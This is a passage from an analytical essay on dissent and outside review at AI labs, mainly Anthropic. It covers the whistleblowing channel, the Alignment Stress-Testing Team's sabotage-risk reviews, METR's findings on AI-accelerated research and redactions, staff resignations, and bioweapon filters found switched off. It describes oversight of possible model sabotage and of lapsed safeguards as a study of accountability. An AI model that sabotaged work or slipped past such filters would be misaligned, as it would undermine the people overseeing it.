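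Scarce skills seem to be the most dependable source of leverage for staff. According to Curi, companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. But this gives the most influence to the few employees who are hardest to replace, whether or not they are right, and almost none to a red teamer on a short contract. It also doesn't protect every researcher, since OpenAI dismissed three safety specialists the day before Curi's article appeared.

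A secret ballot would show leaders how many employees share an objection. An outside body could ask all staff whether they think a model is safe to release, and report the totals to the board. Employees who were too nervous to join the 3% on a public list could then object, and those whose colleagues had all signed could disagree with them. But a ballot would put less pressure on management than the 2023 letter did, because voting would not involve a threat to leave.

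## Reporting channels, outside reviewers and resignations at Anthropic

Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and several colleagues founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its direction. Anthropic's leaders say they welcome disagreement, and as former dissenters they should know how easily a company can ignore it. Like their rivals, they should be judged by what happens when somebody contradicts them.

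### Reporting a breach of the safety policy

Anthropic's main promises about dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). In December 2025 the company published its rules for reporting breaches of that policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, explains how the rules work.

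An employee or director can report a suspected breach anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting tool. Outside evaluators who work with Anthropic seem to be able to use it too, although the proposed federal whistleblower bill would not cover many of them. An Anthropic employee has said publicly that the form works from a personal device, even after someone has left the company, and that it gives each person a password so they can return to answer questions without revealing their name.

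Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan held that job in December 2025, and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, held it by November 2026. A report about the officer's behaviour goes to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister.

An independent director would be a better recipient than the officer for some complaints. The officer and the chief executive decide whether each of the company's risk reports is adequate, so an employee who thought a report was misleading would be complaining to someone who had approved it. California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the company to show its directors the disclosures that covered employees file under that law.

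Anthropic considers an employee who raises such a concern internally to be legally protected from retaliation. AIWI asked which law the company meant, a fair question because Anthropic's opinion of the law does not bind a court.

AIWI also cites figures from the American financial regulator showing that 75% of the whistleblowers whose cases succeeded in 2021 had gone to their employer first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, going to the employer first would make retaliation about six times as likely (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). Some of that difference is unavoidable because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about, which is also a good argument for letting people report anonymously.

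The reporting policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who thinks the company is following that policy faithfully but that it is too weak has no breach to report. Other misconduct falls under rules that Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the system works through internal and external reviews. It has informally given METR some information about how much staff use it, but AIWI was still asking for regular public figures. The most useful information would be how many people reported anonymously, which indicates how far they trust the company, and what changed after the reports.

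OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic was second to publish one, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative credits it with doing so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral hadn't published complete policies by then.

Anthropic's record on exit agreements is better than OpenAI's but still flawed. In July 2024 McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said the company was removing them, would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns and had never tied them to vested equity.

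### Critics on the payroll

Anthropic also assigns some staff to contradict it. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviews the company's arguments that its models are unlikely to sabotage people's work, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. The team resembles a decision red team because it attacks the case for going ahead as well as the model.

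Anthropic shared the team's criticism with METR again the next year, along with five passages that it had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This makes the internal critics harder to ignore, because an outsider can notice if managers leave an objection unanswered and say so in public.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, the trend that worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the version of the safety policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic crosses a threshold when two conditions hold. First, the company observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI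 contributed much. Second, the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

METR had already objected to Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it found that the company hadn't adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

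On 14 August Anthropic published its next risk report, covering the period up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

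METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The wording matters because the threshold was two. If, for example, 1.97 is the best estimate and its standard error is 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would reduce that chance, but a reader of the public version would hardly have guessed that the company thought a figure above 2 was plausible.

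METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning.

Anthropic's staff had noticed the problem and written it down, so this wasn't the kind of groupthink in which nobody inside notices. The doubt was missing only from the version the public could read. Trade secrecy doesn't easily explain the omission, because the private wording became public in November, when Anthropic could have redacted it.

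### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published a broader study of Anthropic's research on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing, the use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its AI, mostly for analysing the data.

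Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

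METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other factors, such as hiring, would account for the rest. People who agree on all the numbers could therefore still disagree about whether AI has doubled the pace of research. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

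Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR wrote that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. METR could still list what was missing and state whether its conclusions depended on it.

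McCandlish replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep a training method secret, since many of his own staff fear a faster race. But the redacted details are also evidence of the danger, so outsiders have to trust the small team that saw them.

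Anthropic limited what METR could investigate as well as what it could publish. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that says safety comes first should want somebody to check that split.

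Anthropic did better than OpenAI on access and worse on publication, by the standard applied to OpenAI. METR called the access Anthropic gave it to the research data "unprecedented", while the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and a narrow set of questions. But those outsiders reported no important removals beyond the ones marked in their text, whereas Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication.

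Anthropic doesn't always use its power over what reviewers publish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let the company veto it entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, the review was light and based only on the company's internal report.

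One solution is to show the full evidence to someone who doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill. METR admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts that the redactions were necessary to get it, but he wants Congress to demand the complete version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, though according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it hadn't done so for the August one.

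### Did Anthropic change its mind?

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what the company told investors with the document it published alongside its newest model.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI hasn't yet doubled the speed of its research |
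| Early November | Anthropic, in its prospectus for investors | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended prospectus | The company has met it |

Anthropic made its final determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

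It is unclear whether METR's review prompted the announcement, which came five days later. Before METR published anything, Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. METR could have influenced that statement too, because Anthropic had been talking to the evaluators since August and must have read their drafts to redact them. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's lawyers insisted on caution in the prospectus, since a company that misleads investors can face expensive lawsuits.

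Whatever the cause, the company moved closer to its critic's position within three months, faster than most of the organisations in the earlier cases. But it didn't concede the point about August. It based its decision on future models and so avoided saying whether the July models had crossed the line, which was what METR had questioned. A short public answer would take Anthropic little effort and would show employees that a well-argued objection gets a reply.

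### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 with plans to study poetry and posted a two-page letter on X. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

Sharma's remark about pressure is the part that bears on Anthropic. It resembles what ethics workers at other companies told Ali and colleagues, but he didn't link it to a particular model or launch. Tech Brew doesn't report that he had first raised a specific objection internally, or how the company answered him. His letter is evidence that a senior researcher was unhappy with how Anthropic lived up to its values, but it is hard to know what the company could have done to satisfy him.

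Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, said he was leaving the AI industry, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He objected to the AI race itself and thought both companies were pushing ahead irresponsibly. The Responsible Scaling Policy's reporting channel could do little about that complaint, since a company can join a race without breaking its own rules.

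Coxon's accusation spread widely, and members of Congress from both parties called for new rules. Anthropic agreed to send Logan Graham, who runs its Frontier Red Team, to the New York hearing where Coxon was due to testify, after the City Council's speaker warned that the company could face a subpoena. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic who had started its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct", and added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

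Neither Reuters nor The Straits Times reports whether Coxon had taken his objection to managers before he left.

### Free speech or a last resort?

Anthropic's defenders can treat these departures as a sign of health. Sharma and Coxon left by choice and criticised the company without any reported threat to their shares, whereas OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Hubinger's post is better evidence because he had a job to lose. The same applies to an Anthropic researcher's remark in The New Yorker, quoted by Tech Brew, about often wondering if "maybe we should just stop."

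Critics can answer that people don't resign over problems they have managed to fix. This is plausible for Coxon, who wanted something that no manager was likely to give him. But to show that raising concerns internally had failed, critics would need evidence that he had asked and been refused, and the same is true for Sharma.

Companies with the same number of public resignations can differ widely in how many disillusioned people leave and how many of those stay silent. Two public resignations could come from a company where four disillusioned people left and half spoke publicly, or from one where 20 left and only a tenth did. It would be more informative to ask everyone who leaves whether they had raised a serious concern, who answered it and whether anything changed than to count resignations. An outside body could collect the answers and publish the totals.

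The two explanations are compatible. Hubinger was free to say in public that his employer's work might kill everyone, and Anthropic continued that work. People at Anthropic may be unusually free to voice a problem, the second of the four steps, without having much more influence over whether the company acts on it, the fourth. A company can domesticate its doubters, as President Johnson's circle did, if it agrees with them about the danger and treats that agreement as proof that it is serious.

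That comparison is a little unfair to Hubinger and others who stay. Many of them believe that less careful companies would build the same technology anyway, so leaving would make things worse. If they are right about their rivals, staying is a considered choice rather than a failure to listen. But the belief is also convenient for people with well-paid jobs at the company, so someone who doesn't hold it should examine it.

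### Does a shared mission narrow the range of views?

People who join Anthropic tend to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that it is better for a careful company to build it than to leave it to others. Someone who does not believe in the danger may see no point in the company's precautions, and someone who thinks even a careful company should not build advanced AI may not apply. The staff could then argue vigorously about how to build AI safely while hardly anybody argues against building it.

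Resignations would make this worse over time. Coxon's departure removed one person who thought the company should stop. Suppose 10% of staff hold that view, 30% of them leave each year, and all their replacements disagree with them. After three years, only 3.4% of staff would hold it (0.1 × 0.7³), without anyone being punished for it.

There is little direct evidence that Anthropic's hiring has this effect. Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe" shows that he thinks his colleagues share the first idea, but not that the company selected them for it. People who share a purpose can also disagree about facts, as the staff did over the speed-up. In the research Esser reviewed, members of close-knit groups often censored themselves less than others did. People who took the job because they fear AI should also be quicker to spot some of its dangers than people who took it for the salary.

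In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon were not running on some contractors' conversations from May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted 11 months. Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This looks like an ordinary oversight rather than the result of a shared belief, but it shows that an organisation that cares about a danger still has to check its safeguards. A culture of open criticism didn't help while nobody knew about the problem.

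Outside evaluators can be independent of a company's money and management and still share its blind spots, because many of them come from the same small community as its staff. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic before or during the study period, received an offer and turned it down. METR handled this properly by disclosing it and having a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff, like many other experts, had not expected AI to speed up research so much.

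Anthropic most needs outside criticism of the belief that justifies its existence, that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. METR wasn't asked to examine that belief, and neither the reporting channel nor the Alignment Stress-Testing Team's reviews of sabotage risk are designed to. Anthropic could give the unredacted evidence to people who think it should stop, and commission them to write the strongest case against its next large training run. The board could then answer them in writing. OpenAI and Google rely on much the same belief about themselves, and should face the same test.
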